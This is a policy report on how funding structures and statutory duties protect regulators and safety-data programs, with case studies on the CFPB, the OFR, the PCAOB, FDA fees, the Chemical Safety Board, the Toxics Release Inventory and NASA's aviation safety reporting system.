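The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding from the Federal Reserve was capped at 12 percent of the Fed's 2009 expenses of $4.98 billion, or about $598 million in fiscal 2013. The cap was indexed to labor costs, which rose by about 38 percent, bringing it to $823 million for fiscal 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, whose budget is not indexed, lost a fifth of its purchasing power over a slightly longer period.

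The arrangement also protected the CFPB from riders. Members of Congress have tried to attach them to spending bills, but the Congressional Research Service notes that this has rarely worked against the bureau. A trade group for payday lenders went to court instead, arguing that the Constitution allows public money to be spent only through an appropriation, and that a bureau that sets its own funding doesn't have one. A federal appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision 7 to 2 in May 2024. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that an appropriation only has to identify a source of public money and the purposes it may serve. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought this gave away Congress's control over public spending.

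The ruling allowed Congress to fund a regulator this way, but it did not oblige Congress to continue.

### The 2025 budget bill

A year later, Senate Republicans tried to end the arrangement through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need in practice. The Byrd rule keeps other policy out of such bills, including provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. The Senate parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, advises on what qualifies.

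The Senate Banking Committee's draft set the CFPB's funding cap at zero, which would have left the bureau with all its duties and powers but no regular funding. The draft also abolished the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of listed companies, and moved its work to the SEC. According to American Banker's *Parliamentarian knocks CFPB funding cut out of megabill*, the draft would have eliminated the OFR as well. TribLive describes that provision as a limit on the fund that pays for the office, which would save nearly $300 million.

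Banking Dive reported in June 2025 that MacDonough had found all three provisions broke the Byrd rule. According to The American Prospect, the committee could keep them only by winning 60 votes or by having the Senate's presiding officer ignore her advice, and the majority leader, John Thune, had ruled out ignoring it.

A week after the ruling, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, revived the CFPB provision with a cap of 6.5 percent instead of zero, and it became law on July 4. The new formula allowed $446 million for fiscal 2025, 46 percent less than before. A senator offered an amendment to keep the old cap, but a different budget rule blocked it, and the bureau's supporters lacked the three-fifths vote needed to waive the rule.

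The Senate's rules stopped a simple majority from closing the bureau but let it cut the bureau's funding by nearly half. A cap written as a percentage is easy to change in a budget bill because the change is plainly budgetary, while abolishing a regulator looks more like policy. That is probably why the PCAOB and the OFR kept their funding laws, although the next attempt could use an ordinary bill or a version that satisfies the Senate's rules.

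### A director who would not ask

The more serious threat to the CFPB came from its own leadership. President Trump fired its director, Rohit Chopra, in February 2025 and later made Russell Vought, who also runs the White House budget office, acting director. Vought told the Fed that the bureau needed no more money that year because its reserves were "excessive." Mick Mulvaney, an acting director in Trump's first term, had skipped a quarterly request in 2018 for a similar reason. Both men used savings meant to cushion the bureau as grounds for not requesting money. The reserves fell from $350 million in April 2025 to $115 million at the end of September.

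By then Vought was also trying to dismiss most of the staff, and a federal judge in Washington, Amy Berman Jackson, had blocked the plan. In November the Justice Department's lawyers offered a new reason to stop the transfers. By law, the money comes from the Fed's "combined earnings," and the department read "earnings" as profits. The Fed had been losing money since fiscal 2023, so on this reading it had no earnings to transfer.

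Jackson rejected the argument on December 30, 2025. She held that "earnings" meant all of the Fed's revenue and called the theory a "transparent attempt to starve" the bureau, as Fortune (2025) reported. Edward Davila, a judge in California, ruled the same way in March 2026, partly because the bureau's director has no authority to decide what the Fed has earned. The Constitutional Accountability Center, which filed a brief in that case for current and former members of Congress, says the court also relied on the history of the 2010 law, whose drafters wanted the bureau to have steady funding. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Federal judge rules CFPB must continue to ask Federal Reserve for funds* (2026) notes that Davila's order has no end date.

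*Why Judge Jackson is wrong* (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026) defends the government's reading. It argues that funding the bureau from a central bank with no profits goes against the statute's text and history and raises a new problem under the Appropriations Clause. The Supreme Court did not consider this question in 2024. Most judges who have ruled on it so far have rejected the government's reading. On September 28, 2026, another federal judge held that the 2025 attempt to halt the funding was unlawful and unconstitutional, according to *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding* (Berry, 2026).

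The money did start again. These are the amounts for fiscal 2026, the first full year under the lower cap:

| Quarter of fiscal 2026 | Requested from the Fed |
|---|---|
| First (October–December 2025) | $0 |
| Second | $145.0 million |
| Third | $75.8 million |
| Fourth | $51.7 million |
| Total | $272.5 million |

The total is about 58 percent of the new cap and 37 percent of the $729.4 million the bureau received in fiscal 2024. With its last request, the CFPB (2026) told the Fed that it was asking only because of the court order and could do its job on much less. Jones (2026), the Fed's chief financial officer, confirmed that the money arrived three days later.

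The courts also protected jobs. In June the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the order against firing nearly two-thirds of the workforce (Berry (2026), *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*). But GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, published on December 1, 2026, found that the bureau still lost 679 employees, almost 40 percent of its staff, through retirements and voluntary departures between January 2025 and July 2026. The bureau closed 83 percent of the examinations it had under way and opened one new enforcement case under its new priorities, compared with 8 to 56 a year before. It says it is reducing the burden on business and respecting the limits of its authority. It did not answer GAO's questions about supervisory trends, so Congress has little information on the effects of these changes.

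The CFPB also uses the lower cap to argue for further cuts, citing it in its staffing plan as a sign that Congress wants a leaner bureau. In July 2026, Vought asked Congress to go further, telling a House panel that the agency shouldn't exist in its current form, according to Law360's *'Bind Our Agency'*. *Senate Dems introduce bill to fully restore CFPB funding* (Berry, 2026) reported in June that all 11 Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee, who are in the minority, back a bill to restore the old funding and lock it in.

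### The Office of Financial Research

The Office of Financial Research (OFR) is the closest existing model for an office that mainly produces data. Regulators went into the 2008 crisis without knowing which firms owed money to which others, so Congress created the office within the Treasury to collect and standardize that information and share it with other regulators.

The office's director can subpoena data from a financial company after finding in writing that the office needs the data and has coordinated with the company's regulator, and a court can enforce the subpoena. Since 2012, assessments that the Treasury collects twice a year from the biggest banks have funded the office. The threshold was $50 billion in assets until a 2018 law raised it to $250 billion. The assessments have no statutory dollar limit and only have to cover the office's expenses.

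The office shrank anyway, without any cut by Congress. In 2017 the Treasury planned to reduce its budget by about a quarter and its staff from more than 200 to about 140. The director must consult the Treasury secretary on the budget, and the first director, Richard Berner, left at the end of that year, before his term was up. The law set no minimum budget, and the banks had no reason to object to a smaller bill. Few people outside finance knew the office existed.

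The office could still do useful work when its leaders wanted it to. In 2024 it issued a rule requiring daily reports on a large part of the market for short-term loans backed by securities, which regulators had barely been able to observe. The reports began that December, more than 16 years after the crisis that showed they were needed. When the Senate committee tried to end the office six months later, former Fed chairs Janet Yellen and Ben Bernanke were among those who objected, according to American Banker.

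### The audit board

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the accounting firms that audit listed companies. Congress created it in 2002, after the energy company Enron and its auditor collapsed. The board sends an annual bill to securities brokers and to listed companies, which are charged in proportion to their market value. Listed companies pay most of the cost, so the auditors they hire have little funding to withhold. Audit firms can still undermine inspections in other ways. In 2018 prosecutors charged former PCAOB employees and partners at the accounting firm KPMG over the leak of confidential lists of audits that the board planned to inspect.

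Supporters of the 2025 plan to eliminate the PCAOB said the SEC could do the board's job. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB elimination plan flies into Byrd rule wall in Senate* reports that the SEC's budget request set aside up to $100 million for the board's duties, a quarter of what the board was then spending. Senator Chris Van Hollen told the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, that the resources were "not there." The plan would also have moved funding for audit inspections into the SEC's budget, which Congress sets every year. Congress has already attached a rider on political spending disclosure to that budget, and it could have restricted audit inspections the same way.

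After the plan failed, the SEC used powers it already had. It approves the board's budget and appoints its members, and since a Supreme Court decision in 2010 it can remove them without showing misconduct. In July 2025 the board's chair, Erica Williams, left at Atkins's request. The board's 2026 budget was about 9 percent smaller than its 2025 budget. That is much milder than the cut in the bill, and inspections continue, but the fee on listed companies did not prevent the cut.

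### Fees for faster reviews

FDA's fees work differently because the agency commits to review deadlines in return. By the early 1990s, drug makers were waiting two years or more for a decision on a new medicine, and FDA did not have the staff to go faster. A 1992 law introduced this exchange for drugs, and a 2002 law did the same for medical devices. Fees now provide nearly half of FDA's budget.

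Congress kept a good deal of control over the fees. FDA can collect and spend them only as far as the annual spending law allows, and it loses the right to charge them if Congress's own contribution falls too low, which stops Congress from using the fees to replace tax money. The programs expire every five years, the current ones in September 2027, and FDA negotiates its targets with the industry before each renewal. Because FDA relies on an annual law, it could not accept new applications that required a fee during the shutdown in the fall of 2025, though it could still spend fees left over from the previous year.

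The clearest test of the fees came in February 2025, when the administration dismissed recently hired staff across the government, including device reviewers whose salaries came largely from fees. Dismissing them saved taxpayers little, and AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association, protested. About a week later, FDA began telling many of the reviewers that it had rescinded their dismissals. The Associated Press reported that the agency was also calling back people who worked on food ingredients, so industry money can't fully explain the reversal. In April, the health department cut about 3,500 FDA jobs. It said it had spared reviewers, but it dismissed many of the people who supported them.

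Companies will defend a service that they pay for and need. Critics worry that an agency that depends on an industry for money may come to serve it. FDA does not lose money by rejecting a drug, because companies pay when they apply and get no refund if they are turned down. The review deadlines are a better reason for concern. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later than other drugs did. FDA staff disputed the data, and few drugs had serious problems.

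How the fees can be spent matters more for data. Until 2002, drug companies' fees could pay only for reviews before approval, and FDA had to use other money to watch for harm afterward. Congress has since loosened this restriction for drugs. Device fees still go mostly to work on applications. A manufacturer benefits directly from a quick decision on its product but has much less to gain from a good system for reporting injuries, so it is unlikely to lobby for one. A charge on AI developers that paid only for testing before release would likewise provide no money for monitoring incidents afterward.

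### The pesticide fees Congress refused

A fee also needs Congress's permission, and industry can lobby against it. Congressional riders stopped EPA from finalizing its 1999 plan to charge pesticide makers more for setting tolerances, the limits on pesticide residue in food. EPA could still collect the old fee, but that fee was less than the cost of the service.

In January 2004 Congress instead enacted a fee schedule, which EPA's regulation copied. The figures had appeared in the Congressional Record four months earlier. Copeland notes that the 2007 renewal went further than the riders and prohibited EPA from collecting any tolerance fees. The agency asked for higher pesticide fees in every budget request after 2004, and Congress refused each year through fiscal 2008.

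EPA did get a working fee system with more predictable income. But Congress still controlled the size of the fees, and the companies that would have paid more had three ways to keep them down: the rider, the new statute and the refusals that followed it.

### Who should control the money

Kate Stith, a law professor at Yale, made the strongest constitutional case for annual control in 1988. She argued that Congress has a duty, not just the power, to limit what agencies spend, and that money from fees belongs to the public as much as money from taxes. Of the four systems, FDA's best meets that standard. The CFPB's partly meets it, because the law caps its funding and Congress showed in 2025 that it could lower the cap by a simple majority. The OFR's and the PCAOB's meet it least, because neither law sets a maximum. An executive official or commission decides how much each body spends, and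 has recently chosen to spend less in both cases.

But Congress can meet its duty to set spending limits without setting them every year. The Constitution restricts the length of appropriations only for armies, and it allows those to last two years. A five-year ceiling indexed to rising costs is still a limit that Congress chose. The duty also does not justify a rider that forbids a particular study, since Congress can hold down an agency's spending without deciding what the agency may study.

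Devins worried less about the Constitution than about the quality of policy made in spending bills. The pesticide fees partly support his concern. Congress blocked EPA's solution for years without passing one of its own, and the riders passed while a separate bill to do the same thing failed. Yet the 2004 fee law was itself part of a consolidated spending act. And the CFPB, which riders could hardly affect, had its funding cap cut by 46 percent in a huge budget bill, after Senate drafters changed the proposed cap from zero to 6.5 percent within a week. Taking a regulator out of the annual spending bill does not guarantee more careful decisions about its money.

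Other critics say that funding outside the annual budget vote lets regulators escape the voters. Members of Congress who opposed the CFPB in the Supreme Court called its regulation "knee-buckling," and supporters of annual funding say it would make the bureau answer to the public. Congress does have less control over the bureau. It can hold hearings, confirm directors and read GAO's audits, but it can't adjust the bureau's priorities each year as it does for other agencies. The bureau still answers to the president, though, and its funding requests have risen and fallen with its leadership, from a skipped quarter under Mulvaney to a record sum under Chopra and then to zero under Vought. After voters elected a president hostile to the bureau, it became much smaller, although Congress had not voted to shrink it that far.

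The law caps the CFPB's funding but sets no minimum, so Congress has little to enforce against a director who wants less money. The judges who ordered the funding requests to continue therefore had to judge what was "reasonably necessary" from the duties Congress wrote into the 2010 act.

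## Duties in statute that courts can enforce

The judges who made the consumer bureau keep requesting money relied on duties that Congress had written into law. Many data programs are authorized in weaker wording. An agency's leaders can stop collecting data if the statute provides only that the agency "may" collect it, but if the word is "shall," people outside the agency may be able to sue. The Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to compel federal agencies to take action they have "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed."

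Courts cannot always enforce a duty, even when the statute says "shall." A federal law told the Bureau of Land Management to keep certain land fit to become protected wilderness, and environmental groups sued to make the bureau control off-road vehicles there. In 2004 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them, holding that judges can compel only a discrete action that the law requires. Under that test, a court could order an agency to issue a reporting rule required by statute, but it probably could not enforce a duty to "monitor" a hazard.

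### A reporting rule that took 29 years

The 1990 law that created the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) required it to issue binding rules for reporting accidental releases into the air, but set no deadline. The board opened in 1998 and learned of accidents from news coverage and the federal spill hotline. In 2009 it asked the public how a reporting rule should work. It received 27 comments, according to the CSB's *Accidental Release Reporting* (2020), and then stopped work on the rule.

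Air Alliance Houston, a clean air group, and several other plaintiffs sued the board in 2017. The board did not deny that the law required a rule. It argued that the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning a concrete injury that a court can remedy, and that its delay had not been unreasonable (*Air Alliance Houston v. U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board*, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia). In delay cases, judges usually consider how long the agency has taken, whether health is at stake and what other work an order would push aside.

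Judge Amit Mehta ruled against the board on February 4, 2019, and gave it 12 months to issue a rule. The board appealed but withdrew the appeal in August (Business Insurance, *Chemical safety board withdraws appeal over accident reporting*, 2019). It published the final rule in February 2020. Companies now have eight hours to report a release that causes a death, a serious injury or at least $1 million in property damage.

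The board had received 586 reports by December 2025, about 100 a year. Of these, 321 involved serious injuries and 90 involved deaths, according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board says reporting rule is yielding lessons learned*. In the three months ending that November, the board received 46 reports, nearly twice the average rate. Accidents may not have become more common, since companies may have been learning about the rule.

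The reports also show how much damage incidents with few casualties can cause. The Chemical Safety Board (2026) described 13 incidents that together killed two people but caused more than $1 billion in damage. Its report was the fourth volume in a series that began in January 2025 and had by then given the probable causes of 94 incidents.

The judge's order covered the rule but let the board decide whether to publish incident data. The board did not start posting basic data on every reported incident, including the company's name and the location, until July 2022, under new leaders. Later leaders could stop posting it, although the public could still request the records.

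### Six requests to close the board

President Trump's budget requests have proposed closing the Chemical Safety Board six times, for fiscal years 2018 through 2021, 2026 and 2027. The 2026 request would have "permanently cancelled" the board by the end of that September. The stated reason was that the board duplicates the work of EPA and OSHA, according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board faces elimination in White House FY 2026 budget proposal*.

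EPA, OSHA and the board may all send people to the same accident, but EPA and OSHA look for violations and can impose penalties, while the board looks for causes and cannot fine anyone. That may explain why the industry defends the board. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts* reported that the American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical companies, lobbied the White House and Congress to keep it.

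For fiscal 2026, the House proposed $8.2 million for the Chemical Safety Board and the Senate proposed $14.4 million. Congress settled on $14 million, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*.

The administration requested no money for the Chemical Safety Board for fiscal 2027, and a House subcommittee's bill in May 2026 offered $8 million. On May 26 a chemical tank collapsed at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, killing 11 workers (Ludwig 2026, *Trump Moved to Eliminate Chemical Safety Board Before Deadly Spill Killed 11*). The bill the full committee reported on June 5 provided the whole $14 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* (2026). The disaster may have changed some votes, but the committee's announcement of the bill did not mention the board. Congress has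 not passed a final bill, so the board is operating on stopgap funding at the 2026 level.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

Congress wrote a stronger duty in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act makes many factories report each year how much of each listed toxic chemical they release or handle as waste. EPA must keep the reports in a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory. The act also lets any person sue a company that does not report, or EPA if it does not set up the database.

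None of this stopped EPA from accepting less detail. Companies with small amounts of a chemical could already file a short form without quantities. In December 2006, EPA raised the limit for using that form for most chemicals from 500 pounds of waste a year to 5,000, of which up to 2,000 could go directly into the environment.

EPA wanted to reduce paperwork and argued that the detailed forms would still cover nearly all the pounds released. GAO estimated that companies could omit the quantities released from more than 22,000 of nearly 90,000 reports. Both could be right, because a few large plants account for most of the pounds. But people who live beside a small plant want to know what it releases, which national totals don't show.

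The 1986 act let EPA change reporting thresholds if the new ones still captured "a substantial majority of total releases." Because the test was based on total releases, EPA had an arguable defense when 12 states sued over its looser rule in 2007. Before the courts resolved the dispute, Congress voided the rule and restored the old one in a spending law enacted in March 2009. Unlike an ordinary rider, this provision did not expire. By then, companies had used the looser rule for two years of reports.

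### The product complaints database

The Consumer Product Safety Commission long had trouble telling the public about complaints against particular products, because the law required it to notify the manufacturer and take steps to check the information first. In 2008, after a series of recalls of toys with lead paint, Congress passed a law ordering the commission to build a searchable public database of reports of harm, and exempted the database from those limits. The commission had 18 months to finish it after sending Congress a plan. It must normally send each complaint to the manufacturer within five business days and publish it ten business days later, along with any reply the manufacturer wants included.

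Manufacturers feared that rivals or lawyers would file false complaints. In February 2011, weeks before the database was due to open, Representative Mike Pompeo of Kansas proposed barring the commission from spending money on it. The House voted 234 to 187 to add the ban to a bill funding the government for the rest of the year.

The Senate voted down the whole bill on March 9, and the database opened two days later. The final spending law, enacted in April, dropped the ban and asked GAO to study the database instead. In August, Congress addressed part of the manufacturers' objection by giving the commission five more business days to look into complaints that a manufacturer called inaccurate, but it left the site open.

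The 2008 law made the commission's duty to run the database "subject to the availability of appropriations," so a ban on spending would have given the commission a good defense in court for not running it. Companies can also sue to keep complaints out. In 2012 a federal judge stopped the commission from publishing a report that linked an unnamed company's product to a baby's death, after finding the report misleading.

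### The vote to end the American Community Survey

The American Community Survey covers about 3.5 million addresses a year and asks about income, housing, commuting and disability. It replaced the long questionnaire that some households used to receive as part of the ten-year census. The law requires people to answer, and some find the questions intrusive.

In May 2012 Representative Daniel Webster of Florida persuaded the House to forbid spending on the survey, by 232 votes to 190. He objected that it was intrusive and that a random survey was not scientific. He was wrong about the second point, because statisticians choose addresses at random so that the results represent the whole country.

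No statute orders the Census Bureau to run the American Community Survey. The census law authorizes the bureau to gather such information, with wide discretion. Other laws depend on the results. The Voting Rights Act, for instance, names the survey as a source for deciding which places must provide ballots in languages other than English, though it also allows "comparable census data."

The survey's users did more than the law to save it. The US Chamber of Commerce, home builders and retailers relied on its local figures and opposed the ban, and the Obama administration also opposed it. The Senate never passed the House bill, and the spending law Congress enacted in March 2013 funded the survey.

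Canada's long census form had less protection because the law lets the cabinet choose the census questions. In 2010 the cabinet made the long form voluntary. A federation of French-speaking communities sued and lost. The response rate fell from about 94 percent in 2006 to 69 percent in 2011, and the statistics agency withheld results for more than 1,100 communities because the data were too poor. A new government made the form compulsory again for 2016.

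### A rider against delay

The arsenic rider of 2001 kept EPA from delaying a new limit for drinking water, and so upheld a duty that Congress had set. A 1996 law had given EPA a deadline for the limit, and EPA issued it in January 2001, cutting the allowed level from 50 parts per billion to 10. The new Bush administration then postponed the limit, saying it wanted to look again at the science and the cost. That September, the National Academy of Sciences linked even very low concentrations to more cancer, and at the end of October EPA announced that the limit would stand.

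Congress enacted the rider in November anyway. Copeland notes that the White House's regulatory review office still called changing or eliminating the rule a "high priority" in a December report, so the rider was worth having even after EPA's announcement.

The rider worked because the rule already had an effective date, and EPA would have had to act to stop it. A similar rider could preserve a reporting requirement by forbidding an agency to spend money on repealing it. It would do much less for a survey, which ends if nobody sends out the questionnaires. Congress can protect a survey better by requiring a minimum amount of spending on it, as it did for writing the greenhouse gas reporting rule.

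### Where enforcement stops

A court can order an agency to do its job, but it cannot give it money. A 1982 law required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide within about four years on any application to build a nuclear waste repository. The commission suspended its review of the planned site at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, after Congress stopped funding the review. In 2013 a federal appeals court ordered the commission to resume the review using the roughly $11 million it still had. The commission's staff finished their safety evaluation in January 2015, and the public got the technical findings. But Congress provided no more money, and the hearings needed for a decision stayed suspended.

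The 1990 law also orders the Chemical Safety Board to investigate every release that causes a death, a serious injury or substantial damage. The board receives about 100 such reports a year and has a budget of $14 million, so it can examine only a few in depth. Courts also cannot fill vacant seats on the board. During Trump's first term it gained only one new member, according to Bloomberg Government, and it had a growing backlog of investigations dating as far back as 2016. It did not clear the backlog until December 2023.

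The requirement of standing also lets some violations go unpunished. In the 1990s an environmental group prepared to sue a Chicago steel company that had never filed the forms required by the 1986 right-to-know law, the first of which were due in 1988. The company then filed them all. In 1998 the Supreme Court held that the group had no standing, because the forms were now in and any penalties would go to the Treasury. A firm could therefore keep its data secret for years and escape a citizen's lawsuit by reporting just before the suit began. People have a better chance when an agency is still withholding information that a law entitles them to, but since a 2021 ruling they have generally had to show that not having it harmed them in some further way.

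Sometimes nobody sues to enforce a duty. Copeland describes a clause in the 2008 spending law that required the Department of Homeland Security to regulate sales of ammonium nitrate, a fertilizer that terrorists have used in bombs. The department had to propose a rule within six months and finish it within a year. Sellers would have had to keep records of their customers, so they had little reason to sue for the rule. The department did not propose it until 2011, and more than a decade after the deadline it still had not issued a final rule.

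A court victory may not last, because Congress can change the law that the court enforced. Two federal statutes require facilities to notify the authorities when they release large amounts of hazardous substances. In 2008, EPA exempted most farms from reporting the ammonia and other gases that animal waste gives off. A federal appeals court struck down the exemption in April 2017, but in March 2018 Congress used a spending law to add an exemption for those emissions to one of the two statutes.

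### What the survivors had in common

| Data | What the law names | Date set by Congress | Basis for a lawsuit | Main defenders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical accident reports | A reporting rule | None | General law on agencies | Environmental groups; for the board's budget, also industry | Rule issued after a court order |
| Toxics Release Inventory | A public database | Yes | Written into the act | States, environmental groups | Congress restored the lost detail |
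| Product complaints | A public database | Yes | General law on agencies | Consumer groups | Opened on time, amended later |
| American Community Survey | No survey in the census law | None | Weak | Businesses, researchers, local governments | Continued |
| Ammonium nitrate sales records | A sales rule | Yes | General law on agencies | Few | No final rule more than a decade later |

All four survivors had users or allies who would notice if the data disappeared. The ammonium nitrate rule had the firmest deadline in the table, but few people were waiting for it. Deadlines seem to help when someone is ready to enforce them, and they make a lawsuit easier to win because the judge does not have to decide how much delay is too much.

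Naming a product also helps. Opponents of the complaints database had to propose shutting down a particular website, which consumer groups could defend. But the survey shows that, even without a named product, data can survive if enough powerful people use it.

Courts decided only one of these cases. The House's attacks on the complaints database and the survey failed because the Senate did not support them, and they might have succeeded if the same party had controlled both chambers. The cases are also few and weighted toward programs that survived, so they can't show how often a duty in statute saves data. The chemical reporting rule is the clearest evidence that such a duty can matter. One lawsuit by a few small groups led the agency to issue the rule, after the agency had shown little interest in doing so and Congress had not pressed for it for nearly three decades.

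## Keeping reports outside the regulator and in more than one place

The lawsuit that forced the Chemical Safety Board to collect accident reports left those reports with the board, whose leaders still decide what to publish. Other arrangements make data depend less on one agency. Reports can go to an organization with no power to punish, which gives people less reason to hide their mistakes. Organizations that answer to different governments, or to none, can also keep copies or continue collecting reports themselves, so that no single legislature can end the collection.

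The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is the longest-running example of an independent host. NASA runs it, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, pays for it.

### Why pilots report to NASA

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Dulles airport, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) says another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but nobody had a way to warn everyone else.

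The FAA set up a voluntary reporting program in the spring of 1975. It recognized that pilots would be discouraged from using the program because the FAA also fines them and suspends their licenses, according to Wiles's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article for the pilots' association AOPA. The FAA asked NASA, which studies aviation but has no power to penalize pilots, to receive and analyze the reports. NASA began doing so in April 1976.

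### What happens to a report

Anyone can file a report online or by mail, but most now arrive through airlines. Many carriers run reporting programs with the FAA and usually a labor union, and they can pass copies to NASA. In its *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing with the White House budget office, NASA expects about 126,000 aviation reports a year, 107,100 of them forwarded by airlines.

Two analysts, typically former pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. They send reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes. Those reports keep the names of the people involved, but all others stay confidential.

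If a report describes a hazard that needs attention, NASA removes the identifying details and sends an alert to an organization that can fix it. NASA cannot order changes, but after one alert in 2023, Los Angeles International Airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could miss in bad weather.

The analysts combine reports about the same event and choose some for fuller study. They may call the person who filed a report to clarify a point. They then label the report by subject and add it, without identifying details, to a public database.

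The top of each form is an identification strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA stamps the strip with the time, returns it and keeps no copy. It later destroys the original report too, so it has no names to hand over if a court or a congressional committee asks for them. The drawback is that researchers cannot link a report to other records about the same pilot or flight.

The returned strip is the reporter's proof of filing. Suppose a pilot strays into restricted airspace, files a report, and the FAA learns of the error from radar. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the license if the pilot meets the conditions in FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021):

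- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified.
- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot reported within 10 days of the violation, or of when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

The legal basis for this bargain is weak. An FAA regulation bars the agency from using the reports in enforcement, but the waiver of penalties appears only in an advisory circular, which does not have the force of law. NASA lists no statute among the documents governing immunity and confidentiality. The FAA could probably withdraw the waiver without asking Congress, although it would lose many of the reports it pays for.

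### Cost and defenders

The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now generally receives more than 10,000. By April 2026 it had received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. Processing costs about $3 million a year, or $24 per report at the volume NASA expects.

The cost is so low partly because most reports get only a quick review. In an older interview with InvestigateWest, Linda Connell, the system's director at the time, said that funding had been flat since 1997 while the number of reports kept reaching new highs. About ten part-time experts looked at every report within three days but fully processed only about 20 percent, and the rest never reached the public database. NASA chose to screen every report and study a fraction of them, and the imaginary AI office with a flat $10 million budget faced the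 same choice.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has survived an earlier FAA threat to its funding. AIN's *Trade Groups Move To Stop ASRS Funding Cut* (2007) describes the agency's warning that it might withhold the money because of budget shortfalls. Two trade groups, representing business aviation and air transport companies, wrote to the FAA that thousands of useful reports would be lost. Aviation Week's *NBAA, NATA CONCERNED ABOUT FUTURE OF AVIATION SAFETY REPORTING SYSTEM*, an undated article apparently about the same dispute, reports that officials had discussed eliminating a remaining $400,000.

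A false alarm in 2025 prompted many people to defend NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. On May 5, NASA asked for public comments on whether collecting the reports was necessary, and Cowing (2025), in *Is NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Doomed?*, wondered whether the administration was preparing to close the system. Two days later, NASA explained that the notice was a routine renewal under the Paperwork Reduction Act. It still received 640 comments, which it described as overwhelmingly supportive.

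No specific threat to the reporting system has emerged since, but NASA, which hosts it, is less secure. The administration's fiscal 2027 request would cut NASA's aeronautics research to $609.5 million, according to *NASA Budget Cuts Focus Aeronautics On Flight Research* (Warwick). Congress fully reversed the cuts planned for fiscal 2026. Because the FAA pays for the reporting system, a cut to NASA research would affect the system only indirectly.

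Pilots defend the system because it can save them from a suspension and they trust NASA to protect them. The FAA says there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management. Airlines and business operators learn about hazards that others have encountered, which they could not do in 1974. Unions have a stake in the airline programs because those programs settle safety problems through corrective action instead of discipline. FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* reports 767 such programs at 262 operators.

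The FAA now protects some other safety information by withholding it. An October 2026 order generally exempts from the Freedom of Information Act any records that industry participants voluntarily give to the U.S. Aviation Safety Team, a partnership of government and industry. According to *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026), the protection can last indefinitely, though it does not cover recklessness or possible crimes. NASA, by contrast, publishes reports without identifying the people who submitted them. The new order lets the FAA publish summaries, but outsiders cannot check them against the records.

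### Why reports do not give rates

A voluntary system can show that a hazard exists but not how common it is. The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = flights × incidents per flight × share of incidents reported

The FAA knows how many flights there are, but if reports double, it cannot tell from the count alone whether flying has become more dangerous or pilots have become more willing to report. Reports to NASA fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the airline industry.

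The people who report are not a random sample either. In February 2026, airline and air taxi pilots sent 4,695 reports and air traffic controllers sent 266, partly because controllers have their own reporting program. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns users that NASA does not verify the reports. The FAA advises against using them to determine trends.

The collision near Reagan National Airport in Washington on January 29, 2025 shows that reports can be a poor substitute for measurement. An Army helicopter hit an airliner that was about to land, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. Pilots and controllers had described close encounters with helicopters there in at least 15 reports to NASA since 1991 (Christie, 2025, *Pilots warned of safety concerns at Reagan National Airport for decades*). Two of the reports, from 1991 and 1993, described the situation as "an accident waiting to happen."

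Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the NTSB, compared six reporting systems, including NASA's, with data on aircraft positions from radar and other tracking. The position data gave monthly averages, converted here to yearly figures:

| Encounters between airplanes and helicopters near the airport | Per year |
|---|---|
| Close calls reported by people, all six systems | more than 18 |
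| Within 500 feet of each other | about 67 |
| Within 1,000 feet | about 790 |
| Within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | about 4,700 |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the regulator had no standard definition of a close encounter and many of the wider passes were probably routine. Even so, aircraft came within 500 feet of each other more than three times as often as anyone reported a close call. The Army's safety system contained no reports of near misses.

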